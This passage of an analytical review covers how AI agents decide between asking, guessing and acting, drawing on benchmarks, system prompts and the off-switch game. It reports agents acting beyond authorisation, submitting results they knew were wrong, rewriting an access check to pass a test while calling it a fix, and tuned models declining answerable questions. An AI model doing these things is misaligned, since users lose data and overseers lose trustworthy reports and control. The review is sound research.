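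Rewards for declining can also make models decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on answering questions with retrieved documents, and it includes several models that other researchers had tuned to abstain. Tuning made one 3-billion-parameter model more cautious but not much better at recognizing when to decline. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before tuning, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Before tuning, it had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that it later declined.

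Bottman and Oblomkov's theory predicts when a model will stop answering altogether. In one of their tests, a small model could answer a school mathematics problem or say "I don't know" for a fixed reward. It got about 70% of its answers right before training, so the break-even reward for "I don't know" was about 70% of the reward for a right answer. The model never ended up declining nearly every problem in runs with a lower reward. A higher reward risks training a model to decline even problems it can solve.

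### Raters who see a single turn

Preference training can discourage questions even when no automatic grader is involved. For example, a rater might compare two responses to a request for a sales report. One is a finished report that ends each day at midnight Pacific time, and the other asks which time zone to use. The rater sees a complete report next to only a question, and never sees the better report that the question would have led to. A rater with no particular time zone in mind will also see nothing wrong with the finished report.

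A modest preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the direct answer over the question 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With a standard reward model and a penalty of weight β on the usual measure of distance from the starting model, training to the optimum would divide the odds of asking by 1.5^(1/β). A model that asked 20% of the time would then ask 14% of the time if β were 1, but only 0.4% if β were 0.1. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so these figures show the direction and potential size of the effect.

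Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of a bias toward guessing over asking in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took recorded conversations from emotional support, English teaching and charity fundraising, and had models write the expert's next message given the conversation so far. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments, which people use to check that they understand each other. Messages from GPT-3.5 were 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain any of these. In the teaching conversations, human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, while the model did so in 0.6%.

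To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first by imitation and then on preferences. Imitation had no clear effect. The longer the preference training ran, the less the model agreed with people about when to ask for clarification. But its rate of clarifying questions did not fall, going from 0.47% to 0.93% of messages, a difference within the margin of error. In a separate set of models trained on human feedback, two kinds of preference training reduced the three behaviors by averages of 7.0% and 12.1%.

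The preference data used for Mistral contained a bias against questions, which appeared in 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of rejected ones. So when only one response in a pair contained a question, that response was preferred at most 43% of the time. Because the preferences were synthetic, they don't establish what human raters would have chosen. The counts also include every kind of question, such as closing offers of further help. The study's findings about 2023 models are mainly of historical interest, but the method of collecting preferences that it criticized is still a plausible source of bias.

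### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed letting the conversation continue before raters state a preference. A rater replies to the model's clarifying question, sees the model's answer, and judges whether it is what they wanted.

Several raters judge each request, because people can mean different things by the same words. Suppose one manager wants days to close at midnight Pacific time and another at midnight Eastern time. A report in Pacific time satisfies only one of them, while a question about the time zone can satisfy both, so the question is preferred. If both managers wanted Pacific time, either response would satisfy both, and the rule for ties favors the direct answer.

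Zhang and colleagues used simulated users in place of human raters. They took factual questions that people had typed into Google and created one simulated user for each different answer that annotators had recorded as acceptable. The main test contained 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had an average of 3.7 answers. A system scores higher on the measure, called F1 and scaled from 0 to 100, when it gives each user the expected answer without adding wrong ones.

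| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences based on the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Preferences based on the later answer beat single-turn preferences by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Single-turn preferences helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. The three systems that ask questions did so every time, so this comparison shows that preferences based on the later answer led to better questions, but not that they taught the models when to ask.

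A separate system could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, imitation alone produced a system that asked about 12% of the time and scored 21.3. Training on preferences based on the later answer raised these figures to 56% and 24.3. A system that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4, so choosing when to ask added less than a point. The trained system's choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. Most of the benefit apparently came from asking more often and asking better questions.

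The simulated users may also have made asking questions look too useful. They knew the answer they wanted, whereas a real manager who asks for a sales report doesn't know the total in advance. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints. This would help explain why asking improved Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions.

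The labels also barely account for the user's time. A question beats the direct answer if it satisfies even one more user, however long it takes to reply. In the sales report example, asking a question is a tenth as bad as making an error, so the question should win only if it raises the share of satisfied users by more than 10 percentage points. Subtracting a penalty for the question before comparing the two responses would make the labels consistent with the escalation threshold.

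### Whether raters are right to dislike questions

One could defend single-turn raters by arguing that most questions a model asks are unnecessary. If so, it is sensible for raters to prefer direct answers, and training the model on that preference helps users.

Raters who rejected clarifying and follow-up questions may often have been right. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask such questions, follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its messages in the emotional support conversations, well above the human supporters' 28%. The model also asked for clarification more often, but its timing matched the humans' no better than chance. Reflection also found that Beam asked needless follow-up questions after some of its training with simulated users.

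But a general bias against questions can be harmful even if most questions are needless. Suppose that of 100 requests, 80 are clear enough that a guess is right 99% of the time, and 20 have a gap that lowers this to 50%. As before, the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a question. An agent that always answers incurs a total penalty of 108, one that always asks incurs 100, and one that asks only about the 20 requests with a gap incurs 28. Raters who always preferred the direct answer would be right about 80 of the 100 requests, but an agent that followed their preference would incur almost four times the necessary penalty.

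The defense holds if errors do little harm. If an error is only twice as bad as a question, always answering is as good as asking about the 20 unclear requests, with a total penalty of 21.6 either way. That ratio is often about right in a chat, where the user sees a wrong guess within seconds and can correct it in the next message. It is less likely to be right for an agent that works for hours on a mistaken assumption before anyone looks at the result. Preferences that suited a chatbot could therefore make an agent built on the same model ask too little.

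## How often current agents ask

Training agents in these ways should make them guess more than they ask, and tests from the first half of 2026 found that they did. Agents that solved most tasks with complete instructions solved few when they had to notice that information was missing and ask for it. But the newest models do much better on the main test, and records of everyday use show that at least one agent asks fairly often. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers used different harnesses and counted different things.

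### A test with hidden gaps

Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, released HiL-Bench in April 2026. They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from two existing benchmarks, choosing ones that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then rewrote each task to contain three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% were missing values, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions.

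Each gap had to block a correct solution, have one exact answer, and be impossible to guess or look up. An annotator could leave out a precise timeout in milliseconds, but not the number of times a program should retry, because an experienced developer would guess three. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if reference models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers.

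The agents worked in SWE-agent, a research harness. Their instructions told them to ask a knowledgeable colleague about anything they couldn't resolve themselves. A language model played the colleague, using a list of the gaps and their answers. It answered questions that targeted a gap and replied only "irrelevant question" to all others. If a question covered several gaps, the model gave the answer to just one.

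Most gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task and ask. An agent may therefore build half its solution on an assumption before seeing a reason to doubt it.

Elfeki and colleagues measure the quality of an agent's questions with a score called Ask-F1. If P is the share of its questions that target a gap and R is the share of gaps that it resolves, then

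Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of R and P, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of them. R is 80% (four of five gaps) and P is 8% (four of 50 questions). Their ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

Ask-F1 gives the two shares equal weight, regardless of how much a question or an error costs. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two questions and resolves two gaps scores 67%, while one that asks ten and resolves all four scores 57%. If each unresolved gap costs 10 and each question costs 1, as in the sales report example, the first agent's total cost is 22 and the second's is 10, so a company with those costs should prefer the second agent despite its lower Ask-F1.

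The table shows the results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved with the asking tool | Gaps resolved | Questions that targeted a gap | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
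| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |

Every model solved a smaller share of the tasks than the share of gaps it resolved, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. The database tasks had four gaps on average, and Gemini resolved 60% of the gaps and solved 34% of the tasks. This is close to what would happen if an agent had an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps. It would resolve all four in 13% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 34% of the time.

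Every model resolved fewer than half of the gaps in the coding tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know enough about ordinary engineering practice to always have a plausible default. Database tasks depend more on a company's definitions, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop in racing data, so gaps are easier to recognize.

### How the models failed

OpenAI's models asked the fewest questions, between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 Pro resolved 23% of the gaps. If the resolved gaps had been spread evenly across the tasks, it would have solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, but it solved 17%. It probably asked about every gap in a few tasks and about few or none in the rest.

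Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and more than half of them did not target a gap. Claude asked 4.7 questions per coding task, and 28% of them targeted a gap, but almost two thirds of the gaps were left unresolved. An agent can therefore ask too many questions in a task and still not ask enough about the gaps. Some of the questions counted as off target may have been reasonable, since the simulated colleague rejected any that were too broad.

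To find out why attempts failed, Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 of them. The OpenAI models failed mostly because they reasoned from wrong beliefs, and having someone to ask barely changed this. They rarely noticed that information was missing, so they saw no reason to ask.

Claude was more likely to notice when something was wrong. In runs without the asking tool, the classifier attributed only 20 database failures to pursuing the wrong goal. In 9 of them (45%), Claude had recognized that its result was wrong or that it was stuck, but submitted the result anyway. With the tool, this happened in 8 of 20 such failures (40%), so being able to ask made little difference.

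Gemini changed the most when it could ask. Its tool-use failures fell from 50 without the asking tool to 17 with it. Without the asking tool, 56% of these failures occurred because Gemini explored a database at length but never ran the essential query. That share fell to 18% with the asking tool, while the share due to wrong queries and similar errors rose from 38% to 82%. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that access to a person made Gemini act, but usually wrongly. The number of wrong queries and similar errors fell, however, from about 19 to about 14.

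### Newer models on the same test

These results describe models from early 2026, and newer ones score far higher. Elfeki and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard, on which the figures appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. In early December 2026 it included the following scores, most of them with a margin of error of four to six percentage points:

| Model | Score |
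|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 24% in the leaderboard's older commentary, so the test or its settings have presumably changed since April. But the newer models also lead by a wide margin on the current list. Guessing almost never solved these tasks when Elfeki and colleagues built them, so a model that solves 77% must usually be finding the gaps and asking about them.

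A person who delegates a task would normally get one attempt, not three. If the three attempts succeeded or failed independently, a score of 77% would mean that Claude Fable 5.2 solves about 39% of tasks in a single attempt. If every failure also came from an unresolved gap, it would be resolving nearly four in five gaps. If it tends to succeed on the same tasks each time, its single-attempt rate is higher than 39%.

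Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored no better than the versions before them, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra. General ability therefore does not seem to determine the score. Training models to ask better questions may explain part of the rise in scores, since Scale AI reported that rewarding well-aimed questions raised a smaller model's Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public, so developers could also have trained on those or on similar ones.

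### The same test in commercial harnesses

On the leaderboard, SWE-agent's instructions encourage questions, but a commercial harness may discourage them. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several widely used harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Claude Code solved 3%. Both harnesses had a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to carrying out the work.

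The researchers then tried to make the agents ask more by adding a written guide on when and how to ask, reminders in the standing instructions, and a second tool for asking. The best version raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

Codex responded strongly to forceful wording. One version of the instructions said that the agent "MUST ask" and would fail the task otherwise, and forbade it to infer answers from existing code. With this version, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. The same version added only 0.9 questions per attempt in Claude Code, which solved 12% of tasks.

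Claude Code responded more to a stricter rule about when it could skip a question. The original guide let an agent skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer. When Trinh and colleagues replaced this with a rule that implicit answers in the code weren't good enough, Claude Code's success rate rose by 22%. This must be a relative increase, since its best result was 15%. The change did not help Codex, which was already asking about as much as it ever did.

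The Codex result shows that a low rate of asking can be a default rather than an inability. Without retraining, GPT-5.5 recognized enough gaps to solve half the tasks once it had clear instructions and a suitable tool. The full setup included both the wording and the tool, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agents used the added tool much more effectively than their built-in one.

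Claude Code's weaker response is harder to interpret. Trinh and colleagues attribute it to Claude's habit of inferring answers, which would make it a product of training. But on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42% in SWE-agent, and GPT-5.5 scored 40%. If the same model asks readily in SWE-agent but rarely in Claude Code, the Claude Code harness is probably part of the reason. The comparison is loose, because the leaderboard combines coding with easier database tasks, and the harness experiment may have used only coding tasks.

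The harness also affected when the agents asked. GPT-5.5 tended to ask early in SWE-agent but to explore first in Codex, where it also often submitted its work despite visible errors.

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the experiment does not measure how many needless questions the forceful wording would cause. An agent told that it will fail unless it asks has, in effect, an escalation threshold near 100%. That threshold works well when each task has several gaps that nobody could guess, but on a complete task the same instruction would lead the agent to ask questions whose answers would not help it.

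### Claude's instructions in the chat app

Developers also adjust how often a model asks through the standing instructions of their chat products. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) archives these instructions for one model, and the version of 16 April 2026 has a section on acting versus clarifying. According to this section, when a request leaves out minor details, "the person typically wants Claude to make a reasonable attempt now". Claude should ask first only if it cannot answer without the missing information, for instance because the user mentioned an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as a search or a calendar could answer the question, Claude should use it before asking the user. The software developer Simon Willison compared these instructions with those for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the section was new.

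Anthropic later removed the section, but the versions of 30 October and 9 November 2026 keep the general preference for acting first in a shorter form. They have Claude try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, ask no more than one question per response, and search for missing personal details, such as the user's location, before asking for them.

Both later versions make an exception for children's medicines. If a user asks about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine and gives neither age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. The stated reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant, so the exception fits the threshold rule.

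According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these instructions apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, so they can't explain how Claude behaved in SWE-agent. They do show that a company can change the balance between asking and acting several times in a year without training a new model.

### Chat models that ask more than their predecessors

An earlier test, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), found a large rise in how readily chat models ask questions. It gave 25 chat models the same 500 open-ended requests, each lacking crucial information. A language model wrote the requests, and another scored each reply by deducting points from 10. For example, a reply lost four points if its questions missed the most important unknown.

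The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24%. Twelve older models scored below 10%, which Sturgeon and colleagues describe as virtually never asking. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The scores depend on what a model asks about as well as how often it asks. A model that asked every time but always about the wrong detail could score at most 60%, so a model scoring in the sixties might almost always ask.

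The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not fit the pattern. It scored 67%, well before its rivals reached that level, but its score fell after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues did not see the same sensitivity in their other checks. If it occurs in agents, it could matter a great deal, because a harness adds its own long instructions to everything the user writes.

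OpenAI's later models nevertheless resolved only 15% to 31% of the gaps in HiL-Bench. A chat model that receives an incomplete message can do little except answer or ask, but an agent can also search files and start work, and its search may turn up something that looks like an answer. Elfeki and colleagues found that agents searching confusing databases often settled on the wrong table or definition.

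HumanAgencyBench can also reward excessive asking. All 500 messages lacked something important, so a model could do well by asking a sensible question every time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the best possible answer immediately. They advise developers against treating the score as a target.

### What Claude Code does in everyday use

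Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial gaps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides each session into turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

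Many accounts of the study, including a summary reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, instead report that Claude asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Both comparisons appear to be correct for the most complex tasks. Cosmic, a software company, reports that Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, a ratio of about 2.3. Since Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, by these figures it must have asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest.

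Claude asks more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. This is weak evidence, because complex tasks contain more decisions and probably more gaps in the instructions. An agent with the same small chance of asking at every gap, however uncertain it was, would also ask more often on complex tasks.

An agent that asks in 16.4% of turns could have good or bad judgment about when to ask. Suppose 20% of turns contain a gap worth asking about, and the agent asks in 70% of those turns and 3% of the others. It will ask in 16.4% of turns overall. But if 60% of turns contain such a gap, an agent that asks in only 20% of those turns and 11% of the others will have the same overall rate. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

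Claude Code's reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude, were varied:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were for vague or incomplete requests, the closest match to the gaps in HiL-Bench. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. This is useful when the user has a preference that the agent can't infer, but a nuisance when any approach would do.

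Claude also seems to have asked too little at times, judging by why users interrupted it. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were probably giving information that Claude should have asked for, though others may have been correcting an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, so some of this behavior may come from training. It adds that product features may also have contributed, such as Plan Mode, in which Claude works out a plan with the user before making changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that the study is limited because it covers one company's product, which people use mainly for software, and because privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking Claude's classifications by reading the conversations.

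The usage study is compatible with Claude Code's 3% on HiL-Bench, because Claude Code could ask in one turn out of six and still almost never resolve every gap in a task with four. The settings also differed. The usage study covered people working with Claude interactively, while Trinh and colleagues ran Claude Code through a software development kit and with a later model.

### Tests that pair complete and flawed tasks

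A test can detect both kinds of error if it includes tasks on which the agent should go ahead. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments for jobs such as booking travel and handling files. One task in each pair is complete. The other has one flaw that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. The agent passes the flawed version if it refuses or asks for clarification without taking the critical action, and it gets credit for the pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acted or always declined would score zero, and one that chose between the two at random would average at most 25%.

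Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the complete tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones, so under-escalation was the more common error. But Claude Opus 4.7 passed more of the flawed tasks (79.0%) than of the complete ones (76.5%), while Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7% of the complete tasks and 43.6% of the flawed ones.

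The type of flaw mattered more than when the agent could detect it. Models got 67% of pairs correct when they lacked a necessary tool, their best result, and 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted, their worst. An agent can't continue without a necessary tool, but it can choose one version of conflicting evidence and keep working. Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference between flaws visible from the start and flaws that appeared only during the work. This is some evidence that HiL-Bench's low scores are not simply due to its gaps appearing late.

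When the flaw became visible only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The models were also no more likely to hold back on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report. If changes did more damage than wrong reports, an agent that followed the threshold rule would hold back more often on tasks that would change something.

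Liu and colleagues cite two other papers that reach similar conclusions about how agents are tested. Luo and colleagues made some tasks in existing web, terminal and question-answering benchmarks impossible, then measured whether and how quickly agents stopped. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that scoring only completed tasks biases agents toward compliance. They propose a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the agent lacks information, verification or authority, and they tested it on 144 scenarios.

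### Whether planted gaps overstate the problem

HiL-Bench selects gaps where guessing is most harmful. Annotators had to reject any gap that an experienced developer could guess or an agent could look up, and the researchers dropped tasks that models solved without asking. In ordinary work, many gaps have an obvious default or an answer in an old file, and an agent is right to fill them in without asking. A low score on HiL-Bench is therefore not evidence that the agent should have asked about these ordinary gaps.

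The scoring is also harsher than most workplaces would be. An agent that resolves three gaps out of four fails the task, just like one that asks nothing. A manager could correct the remaining error, especially if the agent had stated its assumption. Half of all turns in Anthropic's usage data lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user could often catch a wrong guess almost at once.

The simulated colleague rejected broad questions that a person might have answered with "Which part do you mean?" It also wrongly rejected about 9% of valid questions in a validation test. An agent that received "irrelevant question" in reply to a reasonable question might well have stopped asking.

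Other features make the test too easy. The colleague knew every answer, as many simulated users do, and was always available. The agents had three attempts at each task, and their instructions encouraged them to ask. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved almost none of the tasks when run with default settings in harnesses that people actually use.

These biases affect how serious the problem looks, but they don't account for the agents' failure to notice gaps. The same models usually solved the database tasks when they had the missing answers, and they could have gotten each answer by asking a short, specific question. AgentAbstain also found substantial under-escalation, though it put only one flaw in each flawed task, included an equal number of complete tasks, and gave credit for either asking or refusing.

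The tests cannot measure how many real tasks go wrong because an agent failed to ask a question. That number depends on how often requests leave out something the agent needs to ask about, as well as how often the agent misses these gaps. If an agent misses 40% of them, 2% of its tasks will go wrong for this reason when one task in 20 contains such a gap, and 20% will when half do. A request can leave out many details without leaving out one that the agent needs to ask about, so even if almost all real engineering problems are underspecified, as Trinh and colleagues believe, the share with such a gap could be much smaller. To estimate that share, someone would have to take a random sample of real requests and ask the people who made them which of the agent's assumptions were wrong, and which of those errors they would have answered a question to avoid.

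## Why agents act without approval

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks for information it lacks, but an agent can also lack permission. Suppose the disk is full, and the sales agent knows how to delete last year's database backups to make room for the new report. It may be 99% sure that the command will work and the report will be right, which is well above the 90% threshold in the sales example. But that confidence is not evidence that the agent is allowed to delete the backups.

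### How approval differs from clarification

The answer to a clarifying question is just as useful if the agent finds it elsewhere. If an old email gives the time zone, the agent doesn't need to ask the manager. Permission, however, has to come from someone with the authority to give it, so an old email in which a colleague guesses that nobody needs the backups is not enough. Permission also covers only what was agreed to, so a manager who agrees to delete three backups has not agreed to delete a fourth.

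An agent that applies the threshold rule with p as the chance that the owner would agree has to estimate p using the same judgment that the approval is supposed to check. If it misreads its task as covering the backups, it will probably also overestimate the chance of consent. The loss may also fall on someone who never dealt with the agent, such as a colleague whose only copy was in the backups. These are reasons to treat authority as a limit on which actions the agent may consider, as Tang and colleagues do, rather than as one more factor to weigh.

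*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the user's request does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place such as a password file. Under this definition, an agent can finish its task perfectly and still be overeager.

### What a training sandbox leaves out

Reinforcement learning for agents usually takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the developer can discard after each attempt. If an agent deletes backups in a sandbox while producing a report, no owner can approve the deletion or be harmed by it, and the outcome reward depends only on the finished report.

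If the agent passes 80% of the time when it deletes the backups but only 70% when it leaves them alone, because keeping them sometimes leaves too little space for the report, training will favor deletion. Even if deletion made no difference to the pass rate, the reward would not discourage it. An agent that stops to request approval gets no reply and scores 0, as it would if it asked a clarifying question.

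Developers can train against particular harms if they foresee them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. With earlier models, OpenAI had added cautious instructions to protect such changes. It trained GPT-5.6 to protect them without those instructions, while also making the model more autonomous. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything. Such training probably works best for protecting the things that developers thought to include.

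### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) analyzes when an agent would have a reason of its own to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, the agent can act at once, give up, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or veto it. The action is worth U to the person, and giving up is worth 0. The person knows U, but the agent knows only how likely each value of U is. The agent wants whatever is best for the person.

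Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U]. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If asking is free, deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or giving up.

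Suppose deleting the backups is worth +10 with probability 0.9, because it frees space for the report, and −20 with probability 0.1, because someone still needs them. Acting without approval has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the person vetoes the deletion in the bad case. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the request itself lowers that value by less than 2. If it lowers the value by 3, asking is worth only 6 and the agent should act without approval.

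The more certain an agent is that the deletion is harmless, the less incentive it has to defer. If it puts the chance of the bad outcome at q, and acting is still better than giving up, the veto adds 20 × q to the expected payoff. That is 2 when q is 10%, 0.2 when q is 1%, and 0 when the agent is certain. An overconfident agent underestimates q, so it will ask too rarely, as with the escalation threshold.

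A company may want its agent to ask even when the agent is certain. It could penalize any action taken without permission, whatever the result. If getting approval lowers the agent's payoff by 3, a penalty above 1 would make the agent in the first example ask, but an agent certain of gaining 10 would ask only if the penalty were above 3. A harness that blocks the deletion until someone approves it works however certain the agent is.

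The main objection to the argument is that people make mistakes. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e,

which falls below 7 when e is more than about 18%. Someone who approves every request out of habit provides no protection, so deferring is worth the same 7 as acting, minus the cost of the request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize this problem. In their analysis, the more often the person errs, the more uncertain the agent must be for deferring to pay.

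The objection shows that deferring is not always best for the person, but an agent can also use it to rationalize overstepping. An agent that overestimates how often its manager errs will act alone too often.

The assumption that the agent wants what is best for the person is a bigger problem for agents trained on outcome rewards. In the sandbox, deleting the backups raised the pass rate from 70% to 80%, so a veto would lower the expected reward. Uncertainty about what people want encourages an agent to defer only if it is trying to do what they want. A model that had learned to pursue this reward instead would have no reason to defer, even if it were very unsure whether the owner would object.

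### Overeager agents on harmless tasks

Qu and colleagues measured how often coding agents overstep when the user asks for something harmless. They built 500 test scenarios from 101 hand-designed ones, covering 24 kinds of overreach. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. The agent can finish every task without overstepping, but each scenario also contains traps, such as the chance to delete the passwords. As a check on the traps, the researchers required a scripted cautious agent to trigger fewer of them than a scripted reckless one.

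The study covered about 7,500 runs in four harnesses. The researchers logged the agents' commands and file edits, compared the files before and after each run, and used fixed rules to decide whether the agent had triggered a trap. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models tested in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
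|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The highest figure may be unreliable. Qu and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code triggered 14 traps of the most serious kind, but their pass rate for avoiding such traps implies at least 44 in 500 runs. Their rules also flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs as overeager, while two human annotators flagged 15 and 19. The extra flags came from one kind of scenario, which had a faulty rule.

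The differences between harnesses are large, but the experiment didn't test what happens when people can refuse permission. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates of overreach to its asking before continuing. However, they had switched off interactive confirmation for the experiment, including in OpenHands, so no one was approving or refusing actions. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of the tasks, the highest share of the four harnesses, so it didn't avoid overreach simply by doing less. Its standing instructions or tools may have made the difference, but the study doesn't isolate their effects.

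Written limits had a less consistent effect. A pilot with 76 scenarios in Claude Code compared prompts that spelled out the scope of the user's consent with the same prompts without that text. Removing the text raised the rate from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. In the main benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the gap between no stated limits and explicit limits was only 2.6 points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7, small enough to be due to chance. The pilot was also less stable. Repeating it for MiniMax-M2.7 with a different random seed gave a rate of 6.6% without the consent text, instead of 21.1%.

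In one run, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to make a failing test pass. The model rewrote an access check so that it let everyone in, then described the change as a fix. A grader that checked only that test would have given the change full marks, so an outcome reward might encourage this kind of overeager action. The run doesn't show that the model learned the behavior from such a reward.

Training agents against a measure of overreach could teach them not to request approval. Some agents only asked permission to take a forbidden action, such as disabling a security check, and annotators counted some of these requests as overeager. Qu and colleagues propose adding rules to detect such cases. Those rules could have this effect if a developer used them as a training penalty.

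### What developers report about their own models

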